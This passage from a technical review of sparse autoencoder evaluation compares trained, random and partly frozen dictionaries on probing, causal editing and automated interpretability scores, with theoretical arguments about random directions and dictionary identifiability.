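| | Trained | Shuffled | Not reported | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| | Random | Random | Not reported | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Across all twelve of Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries on this layer, including the BatchTopK ones, editing scores rise with explained variance, with a correlation of 0.94. The covariance-start frozen encoder reconstructs activations only about as well as their mean does, and its editing score is the closest to Chanin's 0.29. The two studies probably don't conflict, because the frozen baselines preserved much more of the activation than the fully random dictionary did, and preserving more raises RAVEL scores.

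But reconstruction can't be the whole explanation. Training improves reconstruction and could separately improve how well the latents divide up the attributes, which would also produce a high correlation. Six of the twelve dictionaries have explained variances between 0.43 and 0.61, and among these, better reconstruction didn't bring better editing. Whether the encoder or the decoder was random mattered more. Dictionaries with a trained decoder scored 0.623 and 0.641, while those with a random decoder scored between 0.551 and 0.591. Learned decoder vectors seem to help with editing beyond improving reconstruction, as one would expect if some of them point along directions that the model uses.

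*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) provides some further evidence that reconstruction matters. The paper, which is the source of SAEBench's trained mask, used RAVEL to compare four SAEs for GPT-2 small with the model's own neurons. The SAEs struggled to reach the score of the neurons, which can be edited without any reconstruction. Poor reconstruction could be one reason, but the SAEs may also have separated country from continent less well.

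A direct test would score the random and shuffled dictionaries on RAVEL with the reconstruction error added back. Any score above about 0.5 would then have to come from successful edits. Neither Chanin nor Korznikov and colleagues report this experiment.

### The result may not hold on later layers

Chanin tested the broken dictionaries on one layer of one model, and Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of layer matters a lot. Reconstruction quality apparently made almost no difference to the editing scores of their fully frozen baselines. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the baselines' explained variance ranged from 0.40 to 0.59, but they all scored between 0.491 and 0.494 on editing. On layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, explained variance ranged from 0.00 to 0.47, and the editing scores stayed between 0.48 and 0.50.

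The simplest explanation, already suggested for the Llama dictionary that apparently never fired, is that the model has moved the relevant facts to later tokens by these layers. Damaging or editing the activation at "Paris" then has little effect. Korznikov and colleagues might instead have added the reconstruction error back, but that is hard to reconcile with their scores of 0.400 and 0.423 on Gemma's layer 12. It remains possible for Llama, because they must have adapted SAEBench's RAVEL code, which Chanin notes supports only Gemma-2-2B.

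If this explanation is right, a fully random dictionary on one of these later layers would score about 0.49, and a trained one only 0.51 to 0.53. The wide margin Chanin found would almost disappear, even though the random dictionary would be no better than before.

### Other fully random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and fully random SAEs on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. They took existing SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 and built fully random ones with the same architecture. From each, they selected latents that fired on fewer than 0.1% of inputs and displayed ImageNet photographs at four levels of activation, from the strongest down to the 25th percentile. The lower levels matter because a latent's strongest images can look alike even if the rest have nothing in common.

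Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed a clearer single concept than the random ones. Many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and Korznikov and colleagues write that the distinction from random baselines "is not always sharp". This is weak evidence in either direction, because they gave no scores and did not describe any blind judging of the images. The comparison also covers only how coherent the latents look, so it does not bear directly on probing or editing.

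An untrained SAE is also a fully random dictionary, and Karvonen and colleagues included untrained checkpoints when they tracked SAEBench scores for TopK and ReLU dictionaries with 16,000 latents. Unlike Chanin's random dictionary, these SAEs start with a decoder that is a transposed copy of the encoder, so a latent that fires because the activation points along its random vector adds that same vector to the reconstruction. The reconstruction therefore crudely approximates the activation even before training, which could raise the starting score on RAVEL.

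## Experiments on language models with random weights

In the experiments so far, the activations came from a trained language model, so they contained information the model had learned to compute, even when the dictionary was fully random. Randomising the model and then training the dictionary as usual removes that information. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. SAEs for the random models often had automated interpretability scores close to those of SAEs for the trained models.

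The paper first appeared in January 2025 as "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", the title Korznikov and colleagues cite. That title frames the result as a capability of SAEs, while the later one frames it as a limitation of the metrics. Both readings are defensible. The paper doesn't report sparse probing or causal editing, and its appendices mostly repeat the main measurements with other settings, so it provides only indirect evidence about those two tests.

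### Four ways to remove what a model learned

The experiments used five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At each size, Heap and colleagues compared the trained model with four altered versions:

- Step 0 is the model with the weights it had before its first training step.
- In the fully re-randomised model, Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix. The noise has the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
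- The second re-randomised model is the same except that it keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token at the input, and the matching output weights.
- The noise control keeps all its trained weights but receives a fresh random vector each time a token occurs, so "black" has a different vector on every appearance.

The noise control has trained weights, but its input contains no information about the text, so it should score at chance. The other three have random weights and real input.

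Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 latents active per token and 64 latents for each dimension of the activation, which gives 262,144 latents per SAE for the largest model. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each one. In the main test, called "fuzzing", a language model reads the description and passages with some tokens marked, then judges whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. The score is an AUC, so guessing gets 0.5.

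### Interpretability and reconstruction

On the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The paper presents most of its results as graphs, but it also prints individual scores for 16 randomly sampled latents, two from each of eight layers. These scores average 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for each re-randomised model and 0.49 for the noise control. The averages for the trained and re-randomised models have standard errors of about 0.03, so they are indistinguishable.

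Some of the printed latents from random models have high scores and strange descriptions. One latent in layer 16 is described as "Polite expressions of gratitude" and scored 0.946, but none of its five printed passages contains an expression of gratitude. All five contain a word with the letters "cou", such as "couple" or "Découvrir". The latent may also fire on thanks in other passages, or the judging model may have been able to guess the answers from the marked tokens alone. In either case, a score above 0.9 doesn't guarantee that the description fits the latent's strongest activations.

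Heap and colleagues write that the random versions scored relatively low at 70 million parameters and that the gap between trained and random models narrowed as models got larger. Scores rose with size for every version except the noise control. They suggest the reason is that larger models also got larger dictionaries, whose latents could be more specific. One of their own checks counts against this explanation, so the cause remains unclear. On the one-billion-parameter model, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active per token had similar interpretability scores to the standard SAE, although it reconstructed the activations much worse.

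Reconstruction also looked broadly similar for the trained and random models, and was often far worse for the noise control. The re-randomised models resembled the trained one more closely than step 0 did, especially in the total strength of the latents, probably because their weights have the same scale as the trained model's. That scale carries a little information from training, so step 0 is the cleaner baseline for a model that has learned nothing.

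One common measure of reconstruction is how much of the language model's predictive ability remains when the SAE's output replaces the real activation. This measure can't be compared between trained and random models, because a random model predicts text badly even with its real activations and so has no predictive ability to preserve.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues expected the trained and random models to have different kinds of latents even where the scores agreed. Their measure of this is how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. Take the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy is

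$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "vegetables" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four different words has an entropy of $\log 4$, or 1.39. The paper's values appear to be on a smaller scale. Latents in the noise control fire on many unrelated tokens but average 0.54, which is less than the 0.69 that two equally frequent tokens would give under this formula.

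These are the averages for the printed latents from the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with eight latents behind each number:

| Model | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, random embeddings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
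| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Entropy rises sharply in the later layers of the trained model but stays low in the random models, which means most of the random models' latents fire on one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues report the same pattern in their full samples.

The noise control also has plenty of high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The trained model stands out because some of its latents have high entropy and are also easy to describe. One in layer 16, with an entropy of 0.41 and a score of 0.957, fires on numbers, and its printed passages include street addresses in Austria, Switzerland, Italy and Germany. Four of the trained model's 16 printed latents have an entropy above 0.4 and a score above 0.8, compared with none of the 32 from the re-randomised models and none of the 16 from the noise control.

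The table also suggests that simple latents get higher interpretability scores. In the later layers, the trained model's latents scored about 0.1 lower than those of the random models. Eight latents per cell are too few to be confident of that gap, but it is consistent with the larger samples, where latents with higher entropy tended to score lower. A latent that fires on "vegetables" is easier to describe than one that fires on a certain kind of address. The average interpretability score could therefore fall as a model learns more abstract features.

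Entropy can also miss a latent's dependence on context. A latent that fired on "hand" only in the phrase "on the other hand" would have an entropy of 0, although the model would need to use the context to compute that latent. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and acknowledge that entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly.

### Probing an untrained encoder

Sparse probing needs only activations and labelled texts, so it works on a random model without any changes. Researchers were running ordinary probes on untrained networks well before SAEs became popular. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained text encoders with random, frozen ones on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. The random encoders did strikingly well when the probe had a lot of labelled data, but not when it had little.

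The dependence on labelled data may arise because the probe can learn the tags itself. A random encoder usually keeps enough information to identify each word, so a probe trained on most words with their tags can learn which tag goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks exploited the same ability. With few labels, the probe depends more on information about the tags that the encoder has already extracted, and a random encoder has extracted very little.

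A sparse probe on a handful of latents has too few parameters to memorise a vocabulary, but some of SAEBench's default tasks may not require it to. If a dictionary for a random model has one latent that fires on "le" and another that fires on "der", these would probably detect French and German quite well, especially since SAEBench by default averages each latent over the whole text. Heap and colleagues found single-token latents of this kind in random models. Such latents should help much less with tasks such as predicting which headlines ran on the front page.

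Running both kinds of task on a step-0 model would be a cheap way to find out how much of a sparse-probing score depends on the language model's training. For example, if a dictionary scored 0.85 on French with the trained model and 0.80 with the random one, most of the 0.85 would reflect information that was already in the words. (These numbers are invented.)

### Editing a model that knows no facts

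Causal editing is harder to apply to a random model, because the model has no facts to edit. RAVEL keeps mainly the questions that the model answers correctly, so there would be almost nothing left to test. The cause and isolation scores would be close to zero for any dictionary, however good. SCR and TPP could still be run, because they don't use the model's answers.

However, an intervention can seem to work on a random model if the method is flexible enough to supply the missing behaviour. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, demonstrated this with a more powerful relative of DAS. Their method learns an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that converts an activation into a new set of coordinates. It then swaps some coordinates between two inputs and converts the result back:

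$$\tilde h = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(h) + m\odot\phi(h')\big)$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the activations for the two inputs, and $m$ is 1 for the coordinates to swap and 0 for the rest. If $\phi$ is a rotation, this is ordinary DAS. Sutter and colleagues also let $\phi$ be a neural network with up to ten layers. The score is the share of held-out edits after which the model gives the answer that a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

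One test used a small network that receives four vectors and has to judge whether the first two and the last two either both match or both differ. The hypothesised algorithm compares the vectors within each pair and then compares the two results. With the most complex map, edits to a randomly initialised network produced the predicted answer more than 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

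The second test asked Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters to work out which of two people receives an object. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm stores only whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

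On a random model, the map $\phi$ performs most of the computation. The activation still contains enough information to recover the names and their order, so $\phi$ can learn to extract the order. Its inverse can learn to produce whatever activation makes the remaining random layers output the right name. The model only needs to preserve the input and have some activation that leads to each answer.

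Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. The proof assumes that the network already solves the task, so it doesn't cover their random models. The evidence for those models comes from experiments and is limited, because the learned map failed on names that hadn't appeared in training. The map had apparently learned something specific to the training names, which a test on those same names couldn't reveal. This makes it more important to know whether SAEBench's version of RAVEL tests its masks on new cities, which its description doesn't specify.

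The implications for SAEs are uncertain. A RAVEL mask can only choose among existing latents, so it is much less flexible than a ten-layer network, and the results for linear maps are somewhat reassuring. But even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests the maps had partly learned the task themselves. An SAE's encoder is also nonlinear, and Sutter and colleagues didn't test any SAEs.

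### Two cases where random models scored worse

Heap and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that found clear differences between trained and random models. One of them, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), studied one-layer transformers, and its automated interpretability scores separated trained models from random ones well. Heap and colleagues see this as consistent with their own results, because their smallest models also had the largest gaps. That may be right, but a one-layer model differs from the Pythia models in more than size, and the cause of the size effect is unclear.

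The other case is the chess result from the first section, where Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that dictionaries reconstructed the board well on a trained transformer and hardly at all on a random one (*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*). Heap and colleagues argue that chess transcripts differ greatly from language. In language, an unusual concept such as "serendipitous" is rare, which helps an SAE isolate it. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the same way.

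The scoring method seems at least as important. A board score has a target fixed in advance, and identifying the piece on a square usually requires tracking all the moves so far, which a random transformer doesn't do. An automated interpretability score has no fixed target, so a latent that fires on a single token can get a perfect score. If Heap and colleagues had used only interpretability scores on the chess models, the random one might have scored well too.

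Sparse probing falls between these two tests. It tests for a concept chosen in advance, but that concept may be easy to identify from individual words, just as castling rights were easy to predict from the random chess model's activations.

### Whether the dictionary is wrong about a random model

It is tempting to conclude that SAEs see features where there are none. But a random network preserves a lot of real structure from its input, and an SAE may be describing that structure correctly. Suppose the input is a sum of sparse features, $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$, and the network multiplies it by a random matrix $W$. The result is

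$$Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W f_j)$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so they are still sparse, and we can train an SAE to find the directions $W f_j$ in the usual way. A latent that matches one of these directions correctly identifies a feature of both the input and the activation, even though $W$ is untrained. The most obvious feature of this kind in a language model is the identity of the current token, which fits the low entropies. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs on random models "might faithfully interpret this simple, inherent computation".

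Real networks are nonlinear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random network. They generated the data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance that went through the same network. SAEs could represent the structured data with far fewer active latents than the noise before the network, but the difference was much smaller after it. The random network had apparently made even the noise look sparse. It had a similar effect on GloVe vectors, an older set of word embeddings.

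A random network may therefore create sparse structure as well as preserve it, and Heap and colleagues don't establish which matters more. In their noise control, the SAEs received activations that a deep network had processed, but their latents were impossible to describe. A good interpretability score needs latents that correspond to something in the text, and the sparse structure a network adds by itself doesn't seem to be enough to produce them. The high scores on random models are therefore more likely to come from preserved structure, though good reconstruction could come from either source. The noise control is limited evidence for this because it used trained weights, and Heap and colleagues didn't feed noise to a random language model.

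If this is right, SAEs can describe random models accurately, but their interpretability scores on trained models are less informative. A latent for "vegetables" in a trained model may be genuine and still show only that information about the word is present at that layer. Evidence of learning has to come from latents that a random model wouldn't have. Among the 16 printed latents from the trained model, the four with both high entropy and a high score are the best candidates. Some of the single-token latents might also qualify if they depend on context.

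## Theoretical reasons why random features can score well

Korznikov and colleagues explained their probing results by saying that some latents in a large dictionary will correlate with a concept "by chance". This could mean luck in which texts were sampled or luck in which directions the latents have. Luck in the sample disappears on held-out texts (see the section on sparse probing), so only luck in the directions can raise a benchmark score.

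A trained model's activations differ between French and English texts. A random direction in activation space usually captures a little of that difference, and the best of 73,728 captures a fair amount. The same reasoning applies to a language model with random weights if it preserves the structure of its input, as Heap and colleagues suggest.

### The best of many random directions

A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each text has one activation $x$, a vector of $n$ numbers, and the activations of texts with and without the concept form two equally large Gaussian clouds. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are a distance $D$ apart. Let $u$ be the unit vector from one centre to the other.

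A latent with a random unit vector $r$ as its encoder measures $r \cdot x$. Along $r$, the centres are only $D|c|$ apart, where $c = r \cdot u$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, and the standard deviation is still 1. The best threshold is halfway between the centres, which gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D\,|c|}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$.

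In high dimensions, $c$ is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the chance that $|c|$ exceeds $t$ is at most about $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Among $m$ random directions, one would therefore expect about $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$ to exceed $t$. That number falls to one at

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

which is roughly the best cosine in the dictionary. These are the results for $m = 73{,}728$:

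| Dimensions $n$ | Distance $D$ | Accuracy along $u$ itself | Best random cosine | Accuracy of best random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 10 | above 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.69 |
| 2,304 | 4 | 0.977 | 0.099 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 4 | 0.977 | 0.335 | 0.75 |

The first row uses all 2,304 of Gemma-2-2B's dimensions, but reaches 0.69 only with an unrealistically large separation between the classes. The last row may be more realistic. If activations vary mainly within 200 dimensions, the part of $r$ outside them adds neither signal nor noise, so only those 200 matter. The number 200 is illustrative, not measured.

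The approximation slightly overstates the best cosine, which is typically nearer 0.092 in the first row and 0.307 in the last. These values lower the accuracies to 0.68 and 0.73. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives a related limit for any set of directions, however they are arranged. If a concept's direction is itself random, the best cosine among 73,728 latents can hardly exceed 0.098 in 2,304 dimensions, or 0.326 in 200. Spreading the latents out more evenly would therefore barely help. To do much better, training has to move latents towards the directions that represent concepts.

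The training set is also large enough for the search to find a good direction. With 4,000 training texts, the standard error of a difference in means is about 0.03, while the true difference along the best random direction in the first row is about 1. The chosen direction should therefore do about as well on new texts as on the training texts.

Accuracy rises slowly with dictionary size, because the best cosine grows only with the square root of $\ln m$. With $n = 2{,}304$ and $D = 10$, the accuracy is 0.66 for 2,304 directions, 0.69 for 73,728 and 0.71 for a million. This slow growth fits the earlier observation that searching 73,728 random directions worked about as well as searching the model's 2,304 activation values. Letting the probe combine the best five directions instead of one would raise the accuracy much more, to roughly 0.83.

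### Thresholds and unequal variance

The model leaves out two features of real dictionaries that could change these numbers a lot.

One reason random features can score well is that latents are usually zero. If a latent fires on a share $q$ of the texts and the classes are equally large, a classifier that thresholds the latent can have an accuracy of at most $0.5 + q$, because it gives the same answer for every text on which the latent is zero. With 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, the average latent fires on one token in 461, so its accuracy on single tokens could be at most 0.502.

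SAEBench avoids most of this problem by averaging over each text. If firings were independent, the average latent would fire at least once in 24% of 128-token texts, so it could score at most 0.74. Some random latents fire much more often than average, and the search can choose those. Thresholding therefore lowers scores especially for rare latents, but how much depends on how firing rates vary across the dictionary and how firings cluster within texts.

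The other complication is that real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random direction picks up noise from all of them. If no small group of directions dominates the variance, what matters is the share $s$ of the total variance that comes from the difference between the two classes:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2 \ln m \cdot \frac{s}{1-s}}\,\right)$$

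| Share of variance due to the concept | Accuracy of the best of 73,728 random directions |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.68 |
| 2% | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.86 |

A concept that accounts for only 1% or 2% of the variance can therefore produce scores in the range that random dictionaries reach. If the model is right, random dictionaries should do best on concepts that shift the whole activation, as the language of a text probably does, and score close to chance on subtle ones. To test this, researchers would need to compare trained and random dictionaries task by task, because an average over 35 tasks would hide the pattern.

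### Building activations from random vectors

The best-of-many argument applies to random encoders. A random decoder can do well because many random vectors can add up to something useful even if none is useful alone. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesise that when the decoder stays close to random, the encoder mainly selects vectors from "an expressive random dictionary". They don't claim to have confirmed this mechanism.

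A rough calculation shows that it is plausible. Take an activation pointing in any direction in 2,304 dimensions and choose the 160 vectors, out of 73,728 random ones, that are closest to it. Their cosines with the activation average only 0.066. If we add them with equal strength, their components along the activation sum to $160 \times 0.066 \approx 10.5$. Their other components are random and partly cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{160} \approx 12.6$. The sum therefore has a cosine with the activation of

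$$\frac{10.5}{\sqrt{10.5^2 + 12.6^2}} \approx 0.64$$

After rescaling, this sum reproduces $0.64^2$, or 41%, of the activation's squared length. The isotropic frozen decoder had a similar measured explained variance of 0.43. The close match is partly a coincidence, because real activations are not spread evenly over all dimensions and a trained encoder can produce better strengths. Still, a random decoder can reconstruct a good deal of an activation without containing any of the model's features.

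RAVEL's mask has much less freedom than this, because it can't set a latent's strength. With an L0 of 160, at most 320 latents can change for one pair of cities. If the changes were equally large and the vectors random, the best mask for that pair would produce an edit with a cosine of about 0.2 with the intended direction, compared with about 0.1 for the best single vector in the whole dictionary. The actual cosine is probably lower than 0.2, because one mask has to work for every pair. Fitting the mask can therefore give random vectors some editing ability, but probably not enough for a clean edit.

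### The spherical-cap bound

For the soft-frozen decoder, Korznikov and colleagues offer a probability calculation as "formal evidence" that standard metrics can improve without the SAE learning meaningful directions. It has five steps:

1. Each of the $m$ decoder vectors starts in a uniformly random direction.
2. During training, it must keep a cosine of at least $\tau = 0.8$ with its start. It can therefore point only within a cap of the sphere, up to 37 degrees from the start.
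3. The feature of interest has a direction $Y$ that is unrelated to the starting directions.
4. The chance that $Y$ lies in at least one cap is at most $m$ times the chance that it lies in a particular one.
5. The chance for a particular cap is at most $e^{-n\tau^2/2}$.

Together, these give

$$P(Y \text{ lies in some cap}) \le m\,e^{-n\tau^2/2} \approx 10^{-316}$$

for $n = 2{,}304$ and $m = 73{,}728$. The true probability is even smaller. Using the exact integral for a cap's area, which appears in *Kruskal-Katona for convex sets, with applications* (2019), gives about $10^{-508}$ after multiplying by $m$.

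Each step is correct, and the bound makes it extremely unlikely that a soft-frozen vector points exactly along a given feature, or even close to it. To end up with a cosine of 0.8 with the feature, a vector that can turn at most 37 degrees must start within 74 degrees of it, at a cosine of at least 0.28. By the same bound, the chance that any vector in the dictionary starts that close is at most about $10^{-34}$.

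However, Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the decoder's performance "must therefore" come from combining nearly fixed random directions. This doesn't follow, because a vector can learn part of a feature's direction without matching it. As an earlier section showed, one that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6. The luckiest vector in the dictionary, with a starting cosine of 0.099, can do slightly better:

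$$0.8 \times 0.099 + 0.6 \times 0.995 \approx 0.68$$

The bound also applies only to single vectors, but a group of latents could represent a feature together. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents work only in groups would undermine the main uses of SAEs. That objection is fair, but such a dictionary can still score well on RAVEL because the mask can swap many latents at once.

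They also tested tighter limits with BatchTopK on Gemma's layer 12. For comparison, the next table includes the completely frozen decoder, also with an isotropic initialization.

| Largest turn allowed | Explained variance | Probing, $k=1$ | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 18° ($\tau = 0.95$) | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 26° ($\tau = 0.90$) | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
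| 37° ($\tau = 0.80$) | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores stay fairly stable as the limit tightens from 37 to 18 degrees, and conclude that these metrics are insensitive to the constraint. But the frozen decoder scores much lower on editing, and allowing turns of at most 18 degrees closes about three quarters of the gap between the frozen and fully trained decoders. Editing scores vary by 0.03 to 0.05 between seeds, so the order of the last three rows means little, but the jump from the first row is considerably larger than that variation. This suggests that small learned adjustments matter a great deal for editing. Probing, which doesn't use the decoder, shows no similar jump.

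### Why good reconstruction need not find the true dictionary

A dictionary that reconstructs activations well using few latents has not necessarily found the model's features. Mathematicians studied this problem as "sparse dictionary learning" long before SAEs became popular, and their results guarantee recovery only under demanding conditions.

Without sparsity, we can't recover the model's features from reconstruction alone, because multiplying a dictionary by any invertible matrix and its codes (the latents' strengths) by the inverse leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, but not always all of them. For example, a two-dimensional dictionary might have the decoder vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. The activation $(3,1)$ is 3 times the first plus 1 times the second, but also 2.83 times the third plus 1.41 times the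 fourth. Both codes are exact and use two latents, so we can't determine from reconstruction and L0 which pair the model is using.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved that recovery is possible under quite general conditions. In the simplest version of their theorem, these are:

- Every activation is a combination of at most $k$ vectors from the true dictionary.
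- No two different codes with at most $k$ active entries produce the same activation.
- The data contain enough different combinations of features.
- The learned dictionary is the same size as the true one.
- The reconstruction error on every activation stays below a threshold that depends on the true dictionary.

Any dictionary that fits the data this well must then match the true one, apart from the order and scale of its vectors and an error proportional to the reconstruction error. The theorem also allows partial recovery when the learned dictionary is somewhat too large.

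These guarantees require far more data than is used in current practice. Garfinkle and Hillar give $m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$ as a sufficient number of samples. With 73,728 features and 160 active at a time, that is about $10^{501}$, while Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Far fewer samples may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The limit on error also matters, and Garfinkle and Hillar give a counterexample for errors above it. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular features and each activation contains exactly one, at strength 1. A faulty dictionary could have one latent halfway between the first two features, one dead latent, and 98 correct ones. It would still use one latent per activation, and its explained variance would be 0.99 if the features were equally common, but it would not distinguish the first two features. The trained SAEs on Gemma's layer 12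 had an explained variance of only 0.85, which leaves more room for such errors.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery of the features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an activation almost never contains more than one feature. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) doesn't require the number of features to be known in advance, but it assumes that they are sparse and nearly perpendicular. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, a reconstruction objective can't reliably separate two features that always occur together.

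Even the right dictionary might not determine which latents activate on an input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the same inputs equally accurately while activating different latents. They give four conditions that make an SAE's solution nearly unique: low reconstruction error, dense sampling of the data, sufficiently distinct vectors among the latents that fire together, and enough variety in which latents fire together.

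A random dictionary would score well on distinctness, because the two closest of 73,728 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. Distinctness can make the codes well defined, but it isn't evidence that the vectors are the model's features.

These theorems mostly concern the best possible solutions, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with known, overlapping features. None recovered the full dictionary or merged features, although merging is optimal in a simple two-feature version of the problem. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median best cosine similarity with the true features was only 0.5 to 0.7, and the codes were about ten times denser than the true ones.

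This result gives some support to the lazy-training account. Plascencia's SAEs had no cap on their decoder vectors, yet they typically got no closer to the true features than the cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.68 that a soft-frozen vector can reach in Gemma. The comparison is loose because the data and dimensions differ, and the experiments covered only ten of the 165 planned settings. Still, limiting vectors to a cosine of 0.6 may put them at less of a disadvantage to ordinarily trained ones than the figure suggests.

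### Telling the explanations apart

There are four main candidates for why partly random dictionaries score well, and each suggests a different experiment:

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | Probe fully random dictionaries of different sizes | Accuracy rises slowly, with the square root of $\ln m$ |
| The half left trainable | Randomise that half too, keeping L0 fixed | The score falls to that of a fully random dictionary |
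| The fitted mask | Train a mask on a fully random dictionary and add the reconstruction error back | The editing score clearly exceeds that of an empty mask |
| Small adjustments near the start | Return each soft-frozen decoder vector to its start after training | The editing score falls towards that of a frozen decoder |

For probing, the evidence favours a combination of the first two explanations. A search through random directions can explain scores like those of the frozen encoder and Chanin's fully random dictionary. The frozen decoder's higher scores probably come from its trained encoder. The effect of dictionary size is the least tested, because neither study varied the size of a random dictionary while holding everything else fixed.

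For editing, small adjustments best explain the soft-frozen decoder's scores, given how much even an 18-degree turn helped. The mask may also contribute. Chanin's random dictionary scored far below 0.5 even with a fitted mask, but its poor reconstruction could have hidden a modest contribution from the mask.

In the last experiment in the table, returning the adjusted vectors to their starts could lower the score only because the encoder, which trained alongside them, no longer matches them. A complementary test would subtract the starting direction from each decoder vector and keep only what training added. If the edits still worked with the reconstruction error added back, the learned part would be enough on its own. If they worked only with the starting directions in place, Korznikov and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger.

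## Audits of the metrics: known features, repeated runs and training curves

Some audits of the benchmarks use artificial activations. Researchers choose the features in this data, so they can check directly whether a high-scoring dictionary has found them, which nobody can do on a real language model. Other audits use real activations and test weaker requirements: a score should stay about the same across repeated measurements, and it shouldn't fall as an SAE trains.

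### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features and built each artificial activation as a sum of about 20 of them at random strengths. They trained four SAE designs on this data, all with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, to match the number of true features and how many were active at once. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The closest of 3,200 random vectors would typically have a similarity below 0.4, so chance can't explain a recovery.

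In the simpler version of the test, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contain enough information to find them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU did about as badly, and so did Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries so that a small part of the latents can reconstruct the activation without the rest. Yet these three designs had an explained variance of about 0.67.

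The more realistic version has a long tail of rare features. The most common features occur in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The low percentages partly reflect how rare most of the features are. An SAE that recovered exactly the most common 8% of features would cover about 55% of all occurrences, and one that recovered the most common 43% would cover almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most of the features and still capture most of those present in a typical activation. But explained variance was the same for TopK as for the others, so it did not reveal that one dictionary had found about five times as many features.

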